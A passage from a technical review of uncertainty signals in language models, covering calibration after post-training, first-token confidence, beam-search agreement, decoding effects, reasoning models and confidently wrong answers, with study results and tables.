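*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the splitting cannot change the answer if the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. No reassignment of that probability could then change which option wins. In the example above, the gap between "Sydney" and "Canberra" is 0.05 and the outside probability is 0.25, so grouping can reverse the result, and it does. If "Sydney" instead had 0.52, "Canberra" 0.40 and "It's Canberra" 0.08,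 the gap of 0.12 would exceed the outside probability of 0.08, and grouping would leave the wrong answer in place. Grouping by meaning can therefore help most when answers are full sentences and the leading candidates are close, and it cannot help when every answer has only one possible wording.

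## Measurements of how well uncertainty signals track correctness

Theory predicts that base models are calibrated over meanings when they answer briefly, but the prediction doesn't cover post-trained models or answers that follow a reasoning trace. Most tests of this use fairly small open-weight models, because anyone can read their token probabilities. Developers of the leading models publish few calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 did show how training on human feedback changed the model's calibration.

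### Calibration before and after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested base and post-trained versions on four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning.

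For each question, the prompt included five examples in the desired style, and the model generated 50 answers at a temperature of 1. A simple program extracted the final result from most of the mathematical answers. For the other answers, a second language model extracted a short answer and grouped those that meant the same. The researchers compared semantic confidence with how often the most common meaning was right. If an answer's true share is 0.7, its estimated share has a standard error of about 0.06 with 50 samples and 0.14 with ten.

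Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were calibrated about as well as large ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that pattern doesn't seem to hold for calibration on the meanings of free-form answers.

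Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. An overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its error rate, so a very accurate model can look well calibrated just by making few mistakes. For example, a model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples of each question and is right on 90% of questions has a confidence of 1 and a calibration error of 0.10, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

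A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B helps identify which training stage harms calibration. The versions were the base model, a model with supervised fine-tuning, and a model that had also gone through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of responses that people preferred relative to those they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because only DPO replaces the cross-entropy loss. However, the comparison covers only one line of models. It also can't fully separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, because DPO introduced new training data.

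Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, made base models underconfident on mathematics questions, although they were calibrated when they answered immediately. The right answer can win nearly every vote with only a modest share of the reasoning traces, because faulty traces tend to reach different wrong answers. That share accurately estimates the chance that a single randomly drawn trace is right, so a system that returns one sampled trace could use it as its confidence. A system that votes should not, because the share understates how often the vote is right.

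Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The overconfidence would occur if incorrect reasoning on the harder problems often led to the same wrong answer, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their theory by training small add-ons to predict how each model's answers would divide among meanings, using five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K in all three answer styles. The worse the add-on's predictions, the larger the model's calibration error tended to be. This supports the view that reasoning disrupts calibration because the model cannot predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

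### Detecting wrong answers from one generation or several

Good calibration does not guarantee that a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, so detection needs its own tests. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether a single greedy answer contains as much information about correctness as agreement among many samples. Their method skips punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", takes the 100 most probable candidates for the first token of the actual answer, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If $H$ is the entropy of these candidates, first-token confidence is

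$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}.$$

When the candidates are Canberra at 0.60, Sydney at 0.25 and Melbourne at 0.15, $H$ is 0.94 nats and $\phi$ is about 0.80. An even split between two cities would give a $\phi$ of 0.85. The score is therefore useful for ranking answers, but it is not the probability that an answer is correct.

Three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of short factual questions. For the sampling methods, each model generated ten more answers per question, and the score was the share that agreed with the greedy answer. The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. These are the averages over the six combinations of model and dataset:

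| Signal | Answers generated | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.791 |
| Agreement in the first word | 11 | 0.752 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence beat agreement in meaning by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six combinations, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. The design also put sampling at a slight disadvantage, because the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.7, which hides some of the model's uncertainty, and because the share of ten samples that agree can take only a few values, which produces many ties. Combining the two signals raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so they seem to reflect largely the same uncertainty. For short answers, first-token confidence gives most of the benefit of sampling with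 about one eleventh of the generation compute.

The averages combine datasets with very different scores. With the same models, first-token confidence reached 0.875 on PopQA but only 0.764 on TriviaQA. Even 0.82 is modest for a system that has to withhold answers, as the simulation by Yona and colleagues showed. None of these signals can detect an error that the model makes with consistently high confidence.

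Using first-token confidence also requires that the first token determine the answer. If every reply begins "The capital of Australia is", the model may assign high probability to "The" even when it splits probability among several cities.

Sequence probability is another signal that needs only one generation. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) compared it with average token entropy, semantic entropy and agreement among ten alternatives on six question-answering datasets, using the base and post-trained versions of three models. Their main measure was the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on the average quality of the remaining answers as answers are discarded from most to least uncertain. A PRR of 1 means the signal orders the answers as well as perfect knowledge of their quality would, 0 means it does no better than discarding at random,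 and a negative value means it does worse than random. PRR values are not comparable with AUROC values.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B, base / post-trained | Gemma 3 4B, base / post-trained | Qwen 3 8B, base / post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.410 / 0.344 | 0.471 / 0.292 | 0.376 / 0.289 |
| Average token entropy | 0.422 / 0.364 | 0.476 / 0.317 | 0.407 / 0.297 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.414 / 0.376 | 0.401 / 0.293 | 0.319 / 0.299 |
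| Agreement, random samples | 0.505 / 0.379 | 0.630 / 0.206 | 0.477 / 0.327 |
| Agreement, beam search | 0.543 / 0.417 | 0.650 / 0.252 | 0.478 / 0.355 |

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented as a detector in 2024, was roughly level with sequence probability on the post-trained models in this comparison and behind it on two of the three base models. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the fact that it measures how widely probability is spread across the possible answers to a question, not how well supported one answer is. If Canberra has a probability of 0.60 and Sydney 0.40, the entropy is 0.67 nats whichever city the system returns. Agreement with the returned answer is more useful here because it is 0.60 for Canberra and 0.40 for Sydney.

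Every signal in the table ranked answers less well after post-training, so post-training did more than inflate confidence, which a new threshold could correct. The loss varied widely by model and signal. For Gemma, the score for agreement among beam candidates fell from 0.650 to 0.252, while for Qwen the score for semantic entropy barely changed.

Asking a model whether its own answer was true gave scores between −0.11 and 0.11, close to useless. One possible reason is that, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

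### Why beam search gives steadier estimates

Random samples are an inefficient way to measure agreement when answers are short. With ten samples per question, Fadeeva and colleagues found that 30% to 50% of answers two to four tokens long repeated an earlier sample exactly. A second run also gives a different set of samples and so a different score. Beam search avoids both problems, because it returns distinct answers with known probabilities and gives the same result every time. If $b_1, \dots, b_M$ are the candidates it finds and $y$ is the answer the system returns, the agreement score is

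$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, s(b_i, y), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(b_j \mid x)},$$

where $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1 from a model that checks whether one answer implies the other. The weights matter because the last few candidates may have almost no probability, and counting them equally would exaggerate the disagreement.

However, beam search ignores every answer outside its list, which introduces error. Fadeeva and colleagues compare this error with the random error of sampling and conclude that, with ten candidates, beam search is more accurate whenever its list covers more than 84% of the total probability. That threshold assumes the largest possible sampling error, so passing it doesn't guarantee that beam search is more accurate. Suppose the list covers 85%, every answer on it agrees with the returned answer, and every answer outside it disagrees. The beam estimate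 is then wrong by 0.15, while ten random samples would typically be wrong by about 0.11. A threshold that holds even in the worst case is $M/(M+1)$ for $M$ candidates, or about 91% for ten.

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Beam search matched or improved the agreement score for all six models, and three to five candidates were enough to get most of the benefit on TriviaQA. The gains in the table range from 0.001 to 0.046. All are positive, but several are no larger than the reported margins of error. On the Gemma base model, beam candidates also raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.40 to 0.47. The advantage became negligible once answers reached about seven tokens, a length at which random sampling produces fewer duplicates.

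### How the decoding method changes the signal

A decoder that alters the model's probabilities also alters any uncertainty score computed from them. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured this effect for nine deterministic decoding methods on trivia, summaries, translation and code. They also used PRR, reported here on the same scale as above.

For the post-trained Llama 2 7B, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.63 on trivia under greedy decoding. It was 0.64 under contrastive search, which picks among probable tokens but penalizes those that resemble earlier text. It fell to 0.16 under contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are much more probable under a large model than under a small one, and to −0.13 under SLED, which uses the model's inner layers to adjust the output to make it more factual.

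The average scores help explain these failures. On the same trivia questions, the average negative log probability of an answer was 8.4 under greedy decoding, 1,752 under diverse beam search and −1,721 under SLED. The negative logarithm of a probability can't be below zero, so the numbers SLED produced were no longer probabilities. DoLa, another method meant to improve factuality, reduced average token entropy from 0.13 to 0.05, making the model look more certain. Distorted scores can still help rank answers by correctness. Diverse beam search reached a PRR of 0.64 on trivia with Llama 2, but its PRR was −0.10 with a post-trained Llama 3.

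The practical remedy is to compute uncertainty from the model's original probabilities, stored at a temperature of 1, however the decoder chooses the words. Hashimoto and colleagues did not test this, but it is consistent with what Seifi and colleagues found for low temperatures.

Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that contrastive search gives the best uncertainty estimates on average. For sequence probability, its average lead over greedy decoding was at most 0.01 on each of the three models, too little to justify switching decoders for this reason alone.

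Their results on post-training were mixed. They compared a Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning with a version further trained on human feedback, and the extra training lowered PRR on trivia but tended to raise it on translation. Zephyr-7B, a Mistral model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, had a PRR of 0.65 on trivia. A model trained this way can apparently be overconfident and still rank its short answers well.

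### Reasoning models

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in reasoning models, because the reasoning trace usually determines the answer before the model writes it. The probability of the final token then mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the trace, not whether the trace is sound.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that the probability a model assigned to its answer barely predicted whether the answer was correct. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 700 multiple-choice questions, and challenged each correct answer eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?". To measure confidence, they had the model end with "The correct answer:" and a letter, and averaged the log probabilities of that whole phrase. Confidence clustered at 93% to 95%. Its correlation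 with correctness was 0.07, which was not statistically significant, and its AUROC was 0.57.

Li and colleagues interpret the cluster as systematic overconfidence, but their formula would produce high values anyway. The phrase has five parts, and four of them are fixed words and punctuation that the model can predict almost perfectly. If those four have probabilities near 1, the score is the fifth root of the letter's probability:

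$$\text{confidence} \approx p(\text{letter})^{1/5}.$$

A letter with a probability of 0.70 then gets a confidence of 0.93, and one with a probability of 0.25, equivalent to a blind guess among four options, gets 0.76. The reported scores ranged from 75% to 100%, about the range the formula gives for probabilities from a blind guess to certainty, so the cluster at 93% to 95% is weak evidence of overconfidence. The low AUROC is harder to dismiss, because the fifth root does not change the order of the scores.

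The score did contain some information about stability. Correct answers in the lowest third by confidence changed under pressure 9.3% of the time, against 6.2% in the highest third. But when the researchers inserted the scores into the conversation to make GPT-5.1's answers more stable, its average accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.5% without the scores and 98.9% with random numbers in their place. Accuracy without the scores was already so close to 100% that the test could hardly have shown a benefit.

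Their study did not compare several independent traces for the same question, where a reasoning model's uncertainty is more likely to appear. The underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured shows that such traces can disagree even when the final vote is right. Comparing traces takes more compute, since each additional one may run to thousands of tokens.

The available measures of confidence within a reasoning trace conflict. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to the same traces. The first combines token probabilities with the model's hidden states (its internal numerical representation of the text), and the second uses only the probabilities of the leading tokens. The third stops the trace before a step, samples ten continuations and counts how many are consistent with the original step.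 For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, average confidence was 0.86 by the first measure, 0.67 by the second and 0.70 by the third. With a threshold of 0.8, a trace with average confidence would be accepted under the first measure and rejected under the other two.

Average confidence also changed far less than accuracy did. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 6% of the questions in HLE, a very hard expert-level test. Its average confidence fell only from 0.73 to 0.65 on the resampling measure and from 0.76 to 0.71 on the hidden-state measure. This suggests that a model can produce a stable, locally confident sequence of steps on questions it almost always gets wrong. It is not a test of calibration, because Gani and colleagues designed these measures to compare a model's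 confidence with its wording, not to predict right answers.

### Training that repairs the signal

If post-training weakens the connection between agreement and correctness, a different reward may restore it. Ordinary reward training gives every wrong answer the same score of zero, so nothing discourages a model from repeating one wrong answer until it looks certain. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, added a term that depends on agreement. The model generates eight answers to each training question, and answer $j$ receives

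$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\,\bigl[\,Q_j\,\hat p_j + (1-Q_j)(1-\hat p_j)\,\bigr],$$

where $Q_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat p_j$ is the share of the other seven answers that mean the same. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose four answers are right, three repeat the same mistake and one makes a different mistake. With $\lambda$ at 1, each right answer earns 1.43 and each repeated mistake 0.71, while the isolated mistake earns 1.00. The model learns to agree with itself when it is right and to scatter its answers when it is wrong.

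Yu and colleagues trained three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They tested them on that dataset and three others, and computed confidence from the semantic entropy of 16 samples:

| Model | Calibration error: original / ordinary reward / new reward | AUROC: original / ordinary reward / new reward |
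|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 / 0.186 / 0.108 | 0.747 / 0.767 / 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 / 0.258 / 0.111 | 0.788 / 0.782 / 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.206 / 0.130 | 0.743 / 0.748 / 0.805 |

Semantic entropy achieved AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79 on the original models, a fair indication of how it performs on short answers without special training. Training with the ordinary reward changed little, while training with the new one improved both measures on every model. The difference is largest at the strict thresholds a cautious system would use. With the new reward, a threshold that let through 10% of the TriviaQA questions Qwen answered wrongly also let through about 70% of those it answered correctly, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

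These calibration errors can't be compared with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues define confidence as $e^{-SE}$, where $SE$ is semantic entropy. If seven of ten samples mean Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, this formula gives 0.45, while semantic confidence is 0.7. The AUROC figures don't depend on this conversion.

The agreement term cannot replace the reward for correct answers. When the researchers used it alone, accuracy fell to about 3%, because the model could earn reward by varying its wrong answers without finding a right one. With both terms, accuracy averaged over the four datasets stayed within 2 percentage points of ordinary reward training, though some losses were larger. On HotpotQA, Llama reached 27.0% instead of 30.8%. AUROC improved less on unfamiliar material. On MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions with longer answers, Mistral improved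 only from 0.709 to 0.735.

### How scoring by word overlap inflates detection results

These detection results all depend on correctly labeled answers, and many studies have labeled answers by counting the words they share with a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) criticizes this practice. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that it covers. Against the reference "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference, so a cutoff of 0.3 would label it wrong. Against the reference "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the false answer "Sydney is the capital of Australia" scores 0.83.

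Errors of this kind bias AUROC as well as adding noise, because both the errors and several uncertainty signals, including sequence log probability, depend on length. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are right, 50 are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. A signal based only on length, with short answers rated more certain, contains no information about correctness and has an AUROC of 0.5. If word overlap labels all 50 long answers wrong, the 25 answers still labelled right are all short, while 50 of the 75 labelled wrong are long. The signal's AUROC then rises to 0.83, slightly above the best average in Gabriel and Wang's comparison.

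The choice of quality measure can strongly affect PRR, as results from Hashimoto and colleagues show. For the same Llama 3 translations and uncertainty scores, they found a PRR of 0.60 when they judged quality by BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. PRR was 0.82 with COMET, a trained model that rates translations, and 0.20 with AlignScore, which checks factual consistency. Their trivia results use ROUGE-L, so the high values for Llama 2 and Zephyr may be partly due to answer length.

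Gabriel and Wang used a language model as the judge and tested for a length effect. After they controlled for correctness, first-token confidence had almost no correlation with answer length on PopQA (between −0.02 and −0.04), but a correlation of about −0.18 remained on TriviaQA for two of the three models. The judge was from the same family as one of the models it graded, which may have biased the grades in that model's favour, so using a language model as judge is an improvement but not a complete solution.

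Using word overlap to group answers by meaning can also cause problems, but here it makes detection look worse. Yu and colleagues switched only the grouping to word overlap and kept a language model as the judge of correctness. For the original Llama model, average AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.69, and on MS MARCO it fell from 0.71 to 0.61, probably because sentences with the same meaning often share few words.

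### Short answers and long text

The evidence for these signals is strongest for answers of a few words. First-token confidence works when the reply begins with the answer, and agreement among beam candidates adds some accuracy for answers of up to about seven tokens. For full sentences, comparing random samples by meaning is safer, since the first token may be uninformative and the beam candidates cover less of the total probability.

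Longer outputs are another matter. Hashimoto and colleagues obtained these PRR values for sequence probability under greedy decoding:

| Task and quality measure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, word overlap | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Translation, COMET | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Summaries, factual consistency | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Code, passes its tests | −0.11 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

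The uncertainty signal remains useful for translation, so length alone does not make it fail. The source sentence leaves fairly little freedom in what to write, so uncertainty there often indicates a real difficulty. On summaries, using the signal to discard outputs was no better than discarding them at random. A summary can be worded in many acceptable ways, and a score for the whole text combines uncertainty about these harmless choices with uncertainty about one wrong name or number.

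For code, programs with lower probability were somewhat more likely to pass their tests. Program length does not fully explain this, because average token entropy, which divides by length, also had negative values on all three models. The margins of error were wide, with one standard deviation as large as 0.09, so the size of the effect is unclear. These results do not support rejecting a program because its overall probability is low.

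Uncertainty in a long factual text needs to be measured claim by claim. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into separate claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compute semantic entropy over newly sampled answers to those questions. Semantic entropy is known to work on short answers like these. The method requires many additional generations for every paragraph, and a decoder can't use it to choose the next word because the text must already be written.

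## Wrong answers given with high certainty

A decoder that reacts to uncertainty does not correct errors made with high certainty, so it matters how common these errors are, what causes them, and whether further training can make them detectable.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model that never learned a fact may well give a wrong answer with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues looked for a stranger case, in which a model has learned the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty after a small change to the prompt. In their illustration, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" six times out of six. When the same question follows a few sentences about a school project, it answers "Rome" with a probability of 0.92.

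To find real cases, they started with 70,000 examples from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. They counted a question as known only if the model gave the exact reference answer once under greedy decoding and five more times when sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They asked up to 20,000 of the known questions again, with one of two introductions. In the "Child" prompt, someone with a big school project asks for help with the tricky parts. The "Alice-Bob" prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes and describes two students taking a hard test on which guessing is better than leaving a blank.

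The models now got between 2% and 20% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. These figures exclude the 10% to 45% of apparent errors that a filter discarded, mostly because they might be variants of the right answer.

Certainty again meant the probability of the first answer token (skipping words such as "The"), its lead over the second most probable token, or semantic entropy, here over ten samples. For each measure, Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, using equal numbers of both. Without this balancing, the same procedure would have favoured a low threshold that counted more errors as certain, because right answers far outnumbered wrong ones. The base Mistral model, for example, gave 27 right answers for every wrong one on TriviaQA with the Child prompt.

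Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above even the stricter threshold. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, and about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had one above 0.9. Size didn't help, since Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters made its errors with as much certainty as the 9-billion version, or slightly more.

These are shares of the errors, not of all answers. Mistral made 691 errors on about 19,600 known TriviaQA questions with the Child prompt, so the 20% of errors above the threshold amount to roughly 140 questions, or 0.7% of the total.

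The errors also recur. Simhi and colleagues took the high-certainty errors under each prompt and divided the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. They compared this overlap with that of random sets of errors, and with that of equally many errors at the bottom of the certainty scale. These are the percentages on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability:

| Model | Random errors | Least certain errors | High-certainty errors |
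|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 7.3 | 10.4 | 19.4 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 5.1 | 22.6 | 28.2 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 8.0 | 14.4 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 3.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 8.1 | 19.4 | 35.7 |

High-certainty errors overlap across prompts far more than random sets would, so measurement noise alone does not explain them. But some overlap above chance is expected, because a model that is certain about a question under one prompt tends to be certain about it under another. The least certain errors also recur, and in the base models they recur nearly as often as the most certain ones. Only the post-trained Mistral and Gemma models show a large difference between the two.

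Thresholds on uncertainty miss many of these errors. Simhi and colleagues tested abstention based on first-token probability, the average negative log probability of sampled answers, and the number of distinct answers among the samples. Every method missed a significant share of the errors in all six models, and counting distinct answers did worst. First-token probability misses them almost by definition, since the same threshold defines the errors. The published version of the paper adds that existing methods do better on hallucinations in general. It also introduces a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input, and Simhi and colleagues report that it outperforms those methods on high-certainty errors.

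The study only covers models with at most 27 billion parameters, answers of no more than ten tokens, and prompts that the researchers chose because they cause mistakes. The Alice-Bob prompt is especially questionable because Alice is the smarter student, but Bob answers, and he only needs to get two out of four questions right. A model that gives a wrong answer may be imitating a mediocre student rather than failing to recall a fact.

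The labels are also doubtful. Two of the six published examples look like correct answers. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, where the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the role in the 2018 series, and the reference answer, June Lockhart, played it in the 1960s series. Six examples are too few to show how often this happens, but right answers mislabelled as wrong will often have high certainty, so these errors probably inflate the 10% to 40% figure.

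### Slips, misleading context and false beliefs

High-certainty errors have at least three causes: a slip despite knowledge, misleading text in the prompt, and a false belief learned in training.

The best evidence that some errors are slips comes from steering, a technique that shifts a model's internal activations while it generates. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should mainly help where the model already has the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on questions a model could answer under a plain prompt, but less than 8% of the errors on questions it consistently failed. The difference supports the distinction between slips and missing knowledge, although steering did not correct most of the supposed slips. High-certainty errors despite knowledge occurred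 at rates of 9% to 43%, close to the earlier range.

Misleading context can produce the same kind of certainty in a model that would otherwise have been right. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) used 3,000 questions with supporting passages, which a language model rewrote to contain plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one. On many questions, almost none of the answers given with the false passage were right.

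Their measure of epistemic uncertainty uses the logits $a_k$ (the raw scores) of the $K$ highest-scoring tokens:

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

In the paper's opening example, Qwen2.5-7B is asked to name the US president. Without context, its first token is "Joe", and the five printed scores give an uncertainty of 0.045. After a false statement that an Oliver Trump won the 2024 election, the model begins to write "Oliver" and the uncertainty drops to 0.033. On questions where the models' answers changed from mostly right to mostly wrong, uncertainty stayed low or became more concentrated near zero in all three models, most strongly in Gemma 3.

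One weakness of this measure is that adding the same number to every score would lower $EU$ without changing any token's probability. In the Qwen example, ordinary probabilities happen to agree with $EU$, since the top token's probability rises from about 0.98 to above 0.999. Zhou and colleagues also summarized each answer by its most certain tokens, so their comparison could miss a single uncertain name in an otherwise routine sentence. Still, high uncertainty would be odd here, because a model that repeats what a document states has done what many applications require, and the fault is in the document. Checking the document against another source can reveal the error, but drawing more samples from the same prompt probably won't.

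False beliefs are harder to demonstrate because researchers rarely know what a model learned. One indication comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. When Zhou and colleagues ranked answers given without added context by their average log probability, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81 on ordinary trivia but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA questions are also more open-ended, so misconceptions may not explain the whole difference.

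Much larger models can also be consistently wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a small test in which six leading models matched three written answers to their writers' ages. Three of the models averaged 0.69 to 1.05 correct matches per session, close to the average of 1 expected from random matching, yet their average stated confidence was 73% to 88%. One of them got all three wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with the 14 expected by chance, which suggests that it applied a mistaken rule rather than guessing. However, the models' stated confidence may differ from their token probabilities.

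### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If some errors come from false beliefs, one could try to train a model to recognize where its beliefs are unreliable. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to do this on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the right option. The test questions came from categories absent from the training data.

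Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with two quantities, accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is the probability the model actually gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, regardless of which option is most probable. Its formula is the same as for first-token confidence, with the number of answer options in place of 100.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to one wrong option out of four and 0.01 to each of the others. Its accuracy on this question is 0.01 and its consistency is about 0.88. A model that had learned to recognize its errors would predict a value near 0.01, while one that had only learned to detect its own consistency would predict one near 0.88.

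Training greatly improved the predictions on average. The correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.73 on the test questions, compared with 0.04 when the researchers asked the untrained models for a percentage. But what the models had learned depended on how familiar the questions were. On unseen medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was near zero on many questions where it consistently picked the same wrong option.

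On arithmetic the result was reversed, and the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The models were tested there on easy multiplication after training on data that included harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction, so the test questions were much closer to the training data. When the researchers gave the arithmetic-trained models questions about science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions moved steadily from following accuracy towards following consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data.

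A plausible explanation from Yax and colleagues is that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Its best general evidence that an answer is correct is then the answer's agreement with those beliefs. In a familiar subject, it can also learn from labelled examples which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

This may explain why probes can do better than uncertainty scores. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden state at the last token of each answer and reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79 on TruthfulQA, well above that of the log-probability score. These classifiers learn from labelled answers, and if they behave like the models Yax and colleagues tested, they will lose part of that advantage on unfamiliar subjects. The comparison is loose because those models were compressed, answered multiple-choice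 questions without reasoning first, and predicted their accuracy before answering.

### Making repeated mistakes vary

Another approach changes the model instead of the detector, so that the model's mistakes stop looking certain. Li, Dai and Li (2026) took this approach in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. They found that when the post-trained Llama 3 8B answered questions from SQuAD, a dataset built from Wikipedia, ten times each, about 12% of its wrong answers were word-for-word identical every time. These answers have a semantic entropy of zero, the same as the most certain right answers.

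Both training methods are based on correct answers. Diverse supervised fine-tuning trains the model on several wordings of the correct answer to each question. In diverse DPO, the model generates a list of answers in one output, and the training favours lists with varied wording over repetitive ones. Neither method trains the model on varied mistakes. The training probably works because it discourages the model from putting nearly all its probability on one string. If the model has learned the answer, the new strings are paraphrases and semantic entropy stays low, but if it hasn't, other candidate answers can appear.

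After diverse supervised fine-tuning, semantic entropy rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. At an entropy threshold that accepted 80% of right answers, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

The full results are less impressive, because ordinary fine-tuning on single answers also improved detection. These are averages of the published figures over three post-trained models and three datasets:

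| Training | Mean AUROC of semantic entropy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 40.5% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.736 | 35.5% |
| Diverse supervised fine-tuning | 0.749 | 38.6% |
| Diverse DPO | 0.746 | 41.0% |
| Both diverse methods | 0.761 | 38.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning alone would have produced about two thirds of the improvement from diverse supervised fine-tuning. In two of the nine combinations with Mistral and Llama, the ordinary version was better by more than 0.03. Diverse supervised fine-tuning also lowered average accuracy on TriviaQA from 65% to 58%. Diverse DPO achieved nearly the same detection with no average loss of accuracy, which makes it the better choice in these results.

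Both methods still require nine samples per question in addition to the answer. Li and colleagues found that higher temperatures, nucleus sampling and diverse beam search did worse than the fine-tuned models, so more random sampling is not a substitute. They also report that semantic entropy from a fine-tuned model helps to detect errors made by the original. A system could therefore avoid the loss of accuracy by answering with the original model, but it would have to run both models.

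More variety can also harm detection. Many NQ-Open questions have several valid answers, and when a model's samples include more than one of them, semantic entropy counts the variety as uncertainty. If a model assigns high probability to a false answer, training it to vary its wording may only produce paraphrases of the same mistake. Yu and colleagues' reward addresses this more directly by penalizing agreement on wrong answers, but it works only for questions that come with a known answer during training.

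### How many errors remain within reach

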